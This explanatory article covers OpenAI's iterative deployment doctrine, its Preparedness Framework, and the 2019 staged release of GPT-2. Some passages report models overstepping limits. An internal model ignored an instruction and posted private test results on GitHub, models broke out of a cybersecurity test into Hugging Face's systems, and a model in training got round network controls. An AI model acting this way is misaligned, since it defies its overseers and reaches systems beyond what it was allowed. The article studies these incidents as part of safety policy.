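# OpenAI's iterative deployment doctrine and its continuity view of AGI

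## What iterative deployment means

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive AI systems into real use and applying the lessons from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has built its public case for safety on this practice. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), very roughly a machine that can match or beat people at most things, benefits all of humanity, and it holds that the safest way to do this is through many releases. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contains the boldest wording of the claim, that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

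Under iterative deployment, OpenAI trains a model, tests it, releases it with safeguards, watches how people use it and what goes wrong, and then changes the training, the safeguards and the rules before the next release. With aircraft and medicines, by contrast, engineers and regulators try to establish safety before the public uses the product. OpenAI also tests its models before release, but it doubts that theory and laboratory work can foresee every problem. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI called its approach "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", and gave as a reason that most expert predictions about the field had so far been wrong.

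OpenAI claims three benefits for the practice. First, the company learns about safety and misuse, because real use exposes threats that can guide research on the next safeguards. Second, society gets time to adapt, so people can get to know the technology firsthand, governments can write rules, and the economy can adjust while the stakes are still fairly low. Third, people get the benefits of AI early, which OpenAI expects will spread power and bring in new ideas.

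Of these, only the learning directly affects whether the next model will be safer. Early access would have some value even if OpenAI learned nothing from its users. The safety argument therefore depends on the feedback loop, which works only for failures that somebody notices and understands in time, and whose harm is bearable.

### Staged release, limited access and internal deployment

Iterative deployment applies to a series of systems. For example, OpenAI released o1 and other chain-of-thought models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and said it wanted to learn from real-world usage how to make them useful and safe.

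In a staged release, a developer releases a single system in steps, by model size or by group of users, and studies it between steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that OpenAI released four sizes over nine months, each with more parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), while it and outside partners did research. Staged release gives the developer time for study only while it controls access to the model. In 2022, Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, offering it first on a hosted service, but the model's weights (its parameters, in a file that anyone can copy) leaked after 12 days.

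Limited access restricts who may use a system, for as long as the developer chooses. OpenAI did this in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the plan from the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. At launch, only a small, separately approved group would get a configuration that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Solaiman points out that approved users can still give others access by sharing passwords or screens. The developer also learns less from limited access, because a small group of vetted specialists will not use a model in all the ways the general public would.

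How people get access to a model matters as well as who gets it. ChatGPT is a hosted service that people use through OpenAI's own interface. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 through an API, a connection that lets customers' software send requests to the model. In both cases the model stays on OpenAI's servers, so the company can monitor use or cut off a user's access. Solaiman notes that once people can download a model, they can more easily disable its safety controls, and the developer has trouble tracking misuse. A developer that releases a model this way can still learn from what others publish about it, but it can no longer observe everyday use, as iterative deployment requires.

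Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the model is later released to the public. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes it as the second of three stages. The first is research, when OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Employees then use the models for practical work during internal deployment, and people and organisations outside OpenAI get access during external deployment. Employees may let an internally deployed model use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) each have a section on internal deployment.

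In July 2026 OpenAI pulled back an unreleased internal model over safety concerns. Among other things, the model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and had posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports this incident and also counts as internal deployment a case in which OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Under OpenAI's own three stages, that test belongs to research. The distinction matters because a model can do harm outside the company before any employee has put it to work.

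### What OpenAI means by AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while its 2023 statement defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The later definition is based on intelligence and doesn't mention autonomy or economic work. A system that out-thinks any expert but needs a person to set up each task might therefore meet the 2023 definition but not the 2018 one.

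People have long treated the two as the same. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the Charter's definition the week it appeared and explained it as making machines smarter than people. Neither wording sets a sharp threshold, since "most" and "generally" leave room for argument about when a system qualifies. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI uses the term "AGI" without defining it again. The company has since put less emphasis on AGI. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles published in April 2026 by Sam Altman, the chief executive, deal more with the present and less with a future AGI than the Charter did.

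### Misuse, misalignment and the Preparedness Framework

Misuse is harm that people cause by using a model for bad ends. OpenAI's examples include phishing, scams, surveillance and personalised propaganda. Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from the instructions, intent or values the model should follow. OpenAI's examples are models that cause harmful side effects when acting on a user's behalf, influence people to do things they otherwise would not, or undermine human control. OpenAI also lists societal disruption, such as rising inequality, as a kind of failure. Most misuse will come to light after release because it requires someone to use the model for bad ends, but misalignment can appear wherever a model runs, including inside the company.

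A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities or behaviour before anyone puts it into use. OpenAI's rules for the most serious cases are in its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and ties safeguards to them. The company published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023 and the second, *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. The second version concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

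Under these rules, OpenAI runs automated tests on each model that the policy covers and adds slower studies by experts where it wants more evidence. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best supporting tools they have, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the findings and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

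OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". The 2025 version applies these levels to three fields.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full making of a biological threat without human intervention |
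| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress sustained for months at five times the 2024 pace |

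OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High capability. At Critical capability, it needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release, and the 2025 policy requires it to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that year that it expected to revise the policy before any model reached Critical.

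The case arose in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for a model called Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that later that month the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models meant for deployment, citing both Astra and the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was already rewriting the policy by then, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first for any model.

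The Preparedness Framework is in some tension with iterative deployment. Under it, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that new risks may require strong safeguards against harms that have not yet happened. So for the worst outcomes, OpenAI does not propose to learn from the first occurrence. It has since moved its checks earlier, from release into training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups that will examine the company's models and safeguards from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported those agreements in the week that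 California sued OpenAI over alleged losses of control of its models.

### Why the expected path to AGI matters for release

The continuity view is that the first AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, whereas the discontinuity view is that AGI arrives in a sudden jump from minor systems to world-changing ones.

OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to differ in kind from earlier systems and now expects it to be continuous with them. The change bears directly on release policy. If the next system resembles the current one, studying the current system can reveal the next one's faults, and a developer will learn more when people are using it. If AGI will differ in kind, today's faults are a poor guide to it, and a developer can only practise by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now explains its early reluctance to release GPT-2 this way.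 The company adds that people saw the launch of ChatGPT as either a setback for safety or a chance to learn, depending on which view they held.

Much depends on how new models resemble earlier ones. Progress can be continuous in some senses but not others. For example, successive models may become steadily more useful while the ways they fail change abruptly. OpenAI partly acknowledges this, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

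### Dates, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter | The Next Web |
| 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months | Solaiman |
| 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 through an API | Solaiman |
| 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT as a hosted service | Solaiman |
| 2023 | OpenAI publishes *Planning for AGI and beyond* | OpenAI |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI issues the first Preparedness Framework | OpenAI |
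| 2025 | OpenAI describes AGI as one point in a series of systems | OpenAI |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI issues version 2 of the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Altman publishes new company principles | Heise |
| July 2026 | OpenAI models break out of a test and into Hugging Face | Transformer |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI determines that Astra may have Critical cyber capabilities | Help Net Security |
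| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI says it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework | eWeek |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI designates Astra Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-6 Astra system card | OpenAI |
| 20 September 2026 | A model in training gets round network controls; OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days | IT之家 |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI calls for safety documentation before frontier training continues | OpenAI |
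| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI names its first embedded outside assessors | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | ITPro |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-6.2 system card | OpenAI |
| 18 November 2026 | OpenAI sets out its controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment | OpenAI |

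## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to release the full model. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could continue a prompt for a page or more in passable prose. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects that web pages cover heavily, such as Brexit. The model did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

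### What OpenAI withheld and why

Researchers in this field usually published a trained model along with the paper about it. OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper with only the smallest of the model's four versions and the code for generating text with it. OpenAI withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the training data.

OpenAI's reasons all concerned misuse: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. People could already do all of this, but a language model would make it cheaper. In an interview recorded that day, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage stressed how quickly and how much GPT-2 could write.

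OpenAI said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and it expected some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped the delay would mean fewer organisations had such a model at first and give AI researchers time to discuss when to withhold their work, as people in biotechnology and computer security had long done. OpenAI promised to return to the subject publicly in six months but gave no date for releasing the model.

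Other labs had withheld models before. Brundage told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's decision was new because OpenAI gave misuse as its reason and announced the decision to start a debate. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, compared this to a lawnmower maker leading its publicity by saying that the mower leaks a little oil.

### The dispute over withholding

A day later, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, described the reaction in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He reported that academic language researchers had mostly reacted badly. They saw nothing special in a larger version of an existing model, and they suspected that OpenAI was withholding it to attract press coverage.

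Howard thought the first complaint missed the point, because the social effects of a technology do not depend on its scientific novelty. He was undecided about whether to release the model. He estimated that anyone could train a copy in a month on 80 rented processors for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error. Withholding the model would therefore give the public at least a couple of months to prepare. It would also shut out small groups that might build defences, while a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford to train a copy.

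EFF, a US digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2, but criticized how it had done so. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model but not academics, and it had published a list of dangers without rigorously assessing any of them. EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means keeping quiet about a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it. Nobody could fix society's exposure to fake text that way, and OpenAI had set no date for disclosure.

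Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, wanted OpenAI to release everything. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Zhang (2019) distinguishes destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He thought publicity was a better defence than secrecy against deceptive technologies because they lose most of their power once the public knows about them. He also judged OpenAI's samples too incoherent for direct misuse. He later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong set of raw samples and that the right ones came much closer to OpenAI's hand-picked stories, which somewhat weakened his point about misuse.

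Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied to him in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He argued that people mostly inform one another in words and use pictures as support, so learning to distrust photographs was a much smaller adjustment than learning to distrust text. His main fear was astroturfing, the faking of popular support, because GPT-2 could write any number of short, varied comments. Zelikman conceded that someone would probably put an equivalent model online within months, and that governments and large companies could build their own. He still valued the decision to withhold the full model as practice on a low-stakes case.

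Zhang and Zelikman were closer than the titles of their pieces suggest. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end, and Zelikman would have given non-profit researchers access under contract. They disagreed mainly about whether anyone would use a delay to prepare. Zelikman said he would have favoured a fixed delay if he had believed that lawmakers and AI researchers would deal with the problem in that time.

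### Four releases in nine months

In February 2019, OpenAI announced only that it was withholding GPT-2. It first called its plan a staged release in May, when it published the second-smallest model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes the May plan as a revision of OpenAI's stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own paper on the episode, presents staged release as the course chosen from the start. The February post mentions buying time for discussion, but not a series of steps with study between them.

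| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of its paper on the release and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated paper |

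The last date comes from Synced (2019). OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

In May, OpenAI was already weighing its rivals' progress, and it believed that many groups could already train a model similar to its 355-million-parameter one. It thought this model was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest. It also considered how much human help each model needed to produce coherent text, the demand for good uses, and the signs of misuse it had found.

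### The search for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill or money, who might be ideologues or just curious. The middle tier consisted of people who could program well enough to build a product such as a spam tool. The top tier, known in computer security as advanced persistent threats, consisted of skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for governments.

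OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found people discussing how they might misuse GPT-2, and a few who announced plans to do so. Most seemed to have got the idea from press coverage and understood little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Programmers had built GPT-2 bots for Reddit and Discord that a spammer could have adapted, but OpenAI found no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse.

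This method could detect only people who discussed their plans in public, so it would have missed a competent spammer who stayed off the forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the top tier was the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2 and the hardest to observe. They wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting such groups, and that several governments had experimented with the model. OpenAI also had no record of what people generated with the versions they downloaded.

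### How convincing people found the text

OpenAI gave four outside groups access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied its use by extremists. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin on statistical detection. Under the standard contract, partners reported to OpenAI every four weeks and showed it each manuscript 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The November paper includes full write-ups only from Cornell and Middlebury.

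Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain began by testing hand-picked stories. They had three sizes of GPT-2 each continue a real New York Times article 20 times, then chose the three or four most readable results. (A second note in the paper gives the selection as the best two or three of 25.) Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found the two larger models' stories credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real Times articles. In August, OpenAI had reported a wider gap, with 72% of one group of readers judging GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for the Times.

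Hand-picked stories show what a propagandist could achieve with an editor. The quality of the average story matters more for automated uses such as mass spam, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories per model, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. About 200 people per model, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

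The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more readers. The full model's advantage was in its best stories, which 19 readers gave top marks on all three ratings, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. OpenAI said in November that the small difference in the averages made it more inclined to release the full model.

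The study supports only a narrow conclusion. The models generated every story from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Every reader saw a machine-written story, so the scores have no human baseline. Kreps and McCain also tested the models one after another, so some of the differences may come from which readers took part each time. Comparing each release with the previous one can also make each step look small even when the steps add up to a large change.

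The readers' comments are at least as informative as the scores. One reader noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Many others excused mistakes because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the stories, so these readers did not yet have the public awareness that Zhang relied on.

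### Extremist text

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at Middlebury examined whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their own propaganda. They collected white-supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, and Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of the model on each collection alone. They prompted each copy with "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and used the last sentence of each answer as the next prompt, until they had four linked passages. They produced about 50 such texts per model.

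Each model picked up the vocabulary of its source, and a program that sorted texts by topic could largely separate the four ideologies. The models sometimes strayed from their ideologies. The white-supremacist model, for example, produced a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos included such arguments to rebut them. The study showed that a small group could make GPT-2 write consistent propaganda. It did not measure whether the propaganda would persuade anyone, and the researchers still planned to survey readers.

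### Detecting machine-written text

If platforms could recognise GPT-2's writing, they could remove it, and OpenAI could learn how people were misusing the model. OpenAI's first detector was a simple program that compared how often words and pairs of words occurred. In tests, it correctly classified 88% of texts when the smallest model had written the machine-generated half and 74% when the largest had. Guessing would have scored 50%, since people had written the other half. When OpenAI restricted the model to the 40 most likely next words at each step, the detector scored between 93% and 97%, but spammers could generate text without that restriction.

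By November OpenAI had built a better detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. It recognised the full model's output with about 95% accuracy. Accuracy was highest on long passages and fell below roughly 90% on those shorter than about 70 words, which would include many social-media posts. A detector trained on a large model's output also worked on text from smaller models, but one trained on a small model's output did worse on text from larger ones. Someone with only the small version of GPT-2 would therefore have been poorly prepared to detect text from the full version.

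When machine-written posts are rare, a detector with 95% accuracy can flag more posts by people than by machines. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts on a platform are machine-written, and that the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. It will catch 95 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 written by people. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%, and in November it said that its detector was not good enough to use alone.

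Fine-tuning made detection harder still. OpenAI also tried using the original GPT-2 as a detector, based on the probability it assigned to each text. This method was right 83% to 85% of the time on text written under the 40-word restriction, but accuracy fell to 76% when OpenAI had fine-tuned the writing model on Amazon reviews. In a small sample, the Middlebury group found that Grover, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, missed most of the text from the group's extremist models. But Grover almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flagged posts from one network of accounts would be good grounds for suspicion.

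The fall from 88% to 74% is the most troubling of these results for iterative deployment, because it suggests that misuse of better models would be harder to notice.

### Replication and the final release

By August 2019, while it was still studying GPT-2, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that it could be done. By November, according to OpenAI, other groups had released models larger than GPT-2.

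When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and added that it could not be aware of all threats. This was weak evidence that GPT-2 was safe, because OpenAI had searched mainly where the least capable abusers gathered and would probably have missed the worst misuse. The evidence also came from the smaller models, and the 774-million-parameter version had been public for less than three months.

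The stronger reason for releasing the model was that others could replicate it. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results whatever OpenAI did. They expected staged release to affect mainly low- and middle-tier abusers. They also pointed to good uses of the smaller models, including grammar correction and code completion. OpenAI could therefore have been right to release the model in November, even though its search for misuse had proved little.

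OpenAI never said what evidence would have stopped it from releasing the full model. In August it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its plans. Middlebury researchers then showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2, and OpenAI released the full model. That may have been reasonable, since withholding it would not have kept the technique from extremists for long. But without a threshold set in advance, outsiders could not tell whether the evidence had met a standard or OpenAI had simply kept to its schedule. Solaiman and colleagues found it hard to weigh harms and benefits before publication and called for principled frameworks for such decisions.

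### What the nine months bought

In February OpenAI had a list of fears about GPT-2. By November the delay had produced figures on how credible people found its output and how reliably that output could be detected, as well as a demonstration of how extremists could adapt the model. These findings answered much of EFF's complaint about the missing risk assessment. Some of the work, such as Middlebury's, required access to a model but did not require withholding it from everyone else.

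Cohen made the opposite complaint. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools available to detect their own output. OpenAI's work partly undercuts this argument. Its RoBERTa detector beat detectors built from GPT-2 models of equal capacity, and from May anyone could train a detector on the roughly 250,000 sample texts OpenAI had published for each model and setting. But researchers who wanted to study a fine-tuned version of the full model had to become partners, build their own or wait.

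The delay also influenced other developers for a while. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington released Grover in steps, AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator, and Hugging Face withheld some of its models. This cooperation was voluntary and fragile. Shevlane concludes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, that the existing scientific field is an "insecure footing" for such controls. The Brown students needed nobody's permission to publish a similar model, which they made available to everyone about six months after OpenAI's announcement.

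Opinion at the time was similarly divided. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been very useful for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the gradual release but questioned the fanfare. Few people seem to have studied the method closely since then. The blog post *Staged release* says its writer had seen only one analysis of it.

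OpenAI had trained all four sizes of GPT-2 before it released the first, so what it learned over the nine months could change the timing, the documentation and the detectors but not the model. The case therefore tests only part of iterative deployment. It shows that a developer can release a model in steps and learn something between them, but not that the lessons improve the next system. Whether the caution prevented any harm is unknown, since nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. The stakes were also fairly low, so too much or too little caution would have been bearable.

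Clark later concluded from the episode that the risks people forecast do tend to arrive, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison adds that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. In 2019 Howard had estimated the cost at about $50,000 for someone in a hurry, or about $20,000 for someone willing to buy the processors and wait ten months.

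### Whether OpenAI feared a sudden AGI

In 2025 OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the discontinuity view, an account that Brundage disputed. OpenAI did not give this reason in its announcements of February, May, August and November 2019, and it does not appear in the November paper. The reason given was the misuse of language models. When OpenAI looked ahead, it described a problem that would grow gradually. In February it expected its safety and security concerns to "grow over time", and in August it wrote that the issues with large models would increase.

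Clark came closest to linking GPT-2 with AGI. He told MIT Technology Review that if researchers succeeded in building AGI, they would need many past examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. This supports the part of the 2025 account that describes GPT-2 as practice for something more dangerous. But practice is useful whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually, and Clark did not say which he expected.

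On the day of the announcement, Brundage told 80,000 Hours that the usual division between short-term and long-term concerns about AI was antiquated, because it rested on overconfident views of AI "not being a big deal until it suddenly is a huge deal". He thought the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world". His view can't be taken as OpenAI's, and some of his colleagues may have feared a sudden jump without writing it down. But he helped make the release decision, and his is the only direct statement in these 2019 sources on whether the change would be gradual or sudden.

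## OpenAI's case for gradual release, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps because it was worried about that particular model. By 2023 it was recommending gradual release as the best way to reach AGI. It built this case over three years, partly in posts that launched or explained its products.

### From one model to a general policy

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through its API. OpenAI could not reverse any step of the GPT-2 release, but the API let it admit a few customers, widen access later and cut off anyone who used the model for harassment or spam (OpenAI, 2020). It started with a private beta open only to approved users and reviewed each customer's app before it launched. Reviewers asked who would use the app and how freely they could generate text from their own prompts.

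OpenAI gave two other reasons for keeping the model on its servers: GPT-3 was so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used a copy, and selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work. OpenAI also wanted to see what problems arose in real use, so that it would know better how to deploy later systems. Outsiders can't easily tell how much learning and revenue each influenced the decision to release the model.

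In March 2022, eight OpenAI staff members, including Miles Brundage, wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that deployment had taught the company far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. Their main example was that people had misused GPT-3 in ways OpenAI had not foreseen, or had not expected to be so common. They described a routine of analysing risks before release, starting with a small group of users, running pilots of new uses, monitoring the service and reviewing incidents.

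OpenAI also admitted that it had mistakenly thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic text out of the model's training data less strictly than it might have. It later built programs to detect hate speech, sexual content and other banned material in its models' output, and used them to clean its training data as well. The GPT-2 release had offered no such example of experience with one model changing how OpenAI trained the next.

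The claim that deployment taught "far more" was OpenAI's own judgement, and the company published no incident statistics that others could use to check it. Its internal studies of social impact had often raised more questions than they answered. In a footnote, the staff members said they were not suggesting that every developer should adopt the approach or that it suited every AI system, and noted that some models would benefit more than others from study before deployment.

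OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT that November and called it "the latest step in OpenAI's iterative deployment" of safer and more useful systems. It asked users to report harmful answers and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for feedback, hoping to learn about problems it did not already know of. It said that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, a model that writes code, had informed ChatGPT's safeguards. For example, it said that reinforcement learning from human feedback had reduced harmful and untruthful answers. In this method, people rank a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.

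That example owes less to deployment than OpenAI implied. ChatGPT used the same training method as the earlier InstructGPT models. According to the 2022 post, OpenAI had developed InstructGPT to make progress on long-term alignment problems. Deployment then showed that customers much preferred these models.

ChatGPT's release also departed from OpenAI's routine of starting small. GPT-3 and InstructGPT had begun as private betas, but OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public for free, perhaps because many API customers were already using the model behind it. Willison (2023) quotes a press report that the highest guess among staff for the first week was 100,000 users, but a million people came within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, later said the board had learned of it from Twitter, according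 to SCMP's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. The episode supports OpenAI's view that planning has limits, but it also shows that a developer cannot count on a low-key release staying small.

### The argument of February 2023

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Sam Altman wrote, OpenAI extended the case from language models to AGI. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

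1. People cannot foresee the path of AI well enough to plan for AGI in advance. Most expert predictions have been wrong, and what seems right in theory often turns out more strangely in practice.
2. Developers and society can learn what they need to know by operating real systems, starting with less powerful ones.
3. The stakes are relatively low while systems are weak, so people can afford to make mistakes and correct them.
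4. Without that experience, the world is more likely to face a powerful system with only "one shot to get it right".
5. A gradual transition also gives people, governments and the economy time to adjust.
6. OpenAI should therefore deploy a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each of them.

OpenAI drew its examples of failed prediction from its own history. It had not expected model size to matter so much, and had to change its corporate structure to raise the money for larger models. It had also first thought that it should release everything, which it had come to consider a mistake.

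The conclusion depends on another assumption that OpenAI left unstated, that what people learn from weak systems will still hold for strong ones. The premises are also in some tension, because OpenAI has to judge before every release that its next system will still be low-stakes, and it can't be confident of that if experts predict so badly.

In 2022 OpenAI presented its approach as one company's experience with an API. Eleven months later it called deployment the best way "to carefully steward AGI into existence". It offered little new evidence for this larger claim beyond saying that its best safety work had come from its most capable models.

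Two months after that, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) put the case more simply: "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI now wrote that society "must" have time to adjust to more capable AI. It said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and that later systems might need longer. In December, Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, credited iterative deployment with much of the company's understanding in a statement to a US Senate forum on AI (Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*).

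### What would make OpenAI change course

*Planning for AGI and beyond* seriously qualifies the case for gradual release. OpenAI promised to act as if the risks of AGI were existential, threatening humanity's survival or its whole future, and to become more cautious as its systems approached AGI. It accepted that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, in which case it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The harms it named were help for malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and an unsafe race between developers.

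OpenAI also thought that developers like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It thought they might later need outside review before starting training, and that the most advanced developers might have to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. OpenAI called for public standards on when to stop a training run or withdraw a model.

The possibility of rapid progress is the most awkward qualification to OpenAI's case for gradual release. OpenAI described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", a phrase close to the one it used in 2025. But it also thought that AI might accelerate its own progress, and it expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition started slowly. If the last few systems before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrive within weeks of one another, feedback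 from each release may come too slowly when the stakes are highest. OpenAI said developers should coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Such coordination would be a separate policy from iterative deployment, and OpenAI could not carry it out alone.

OpenAI didn't specify a measurable condition for changing its plans. It didn't say how it would weigh benefits against harms, how much harm would be too much, or what evidence would be enough to decide. The promise to change plans and the proposal for outside review before training both begin with the words "at some point".

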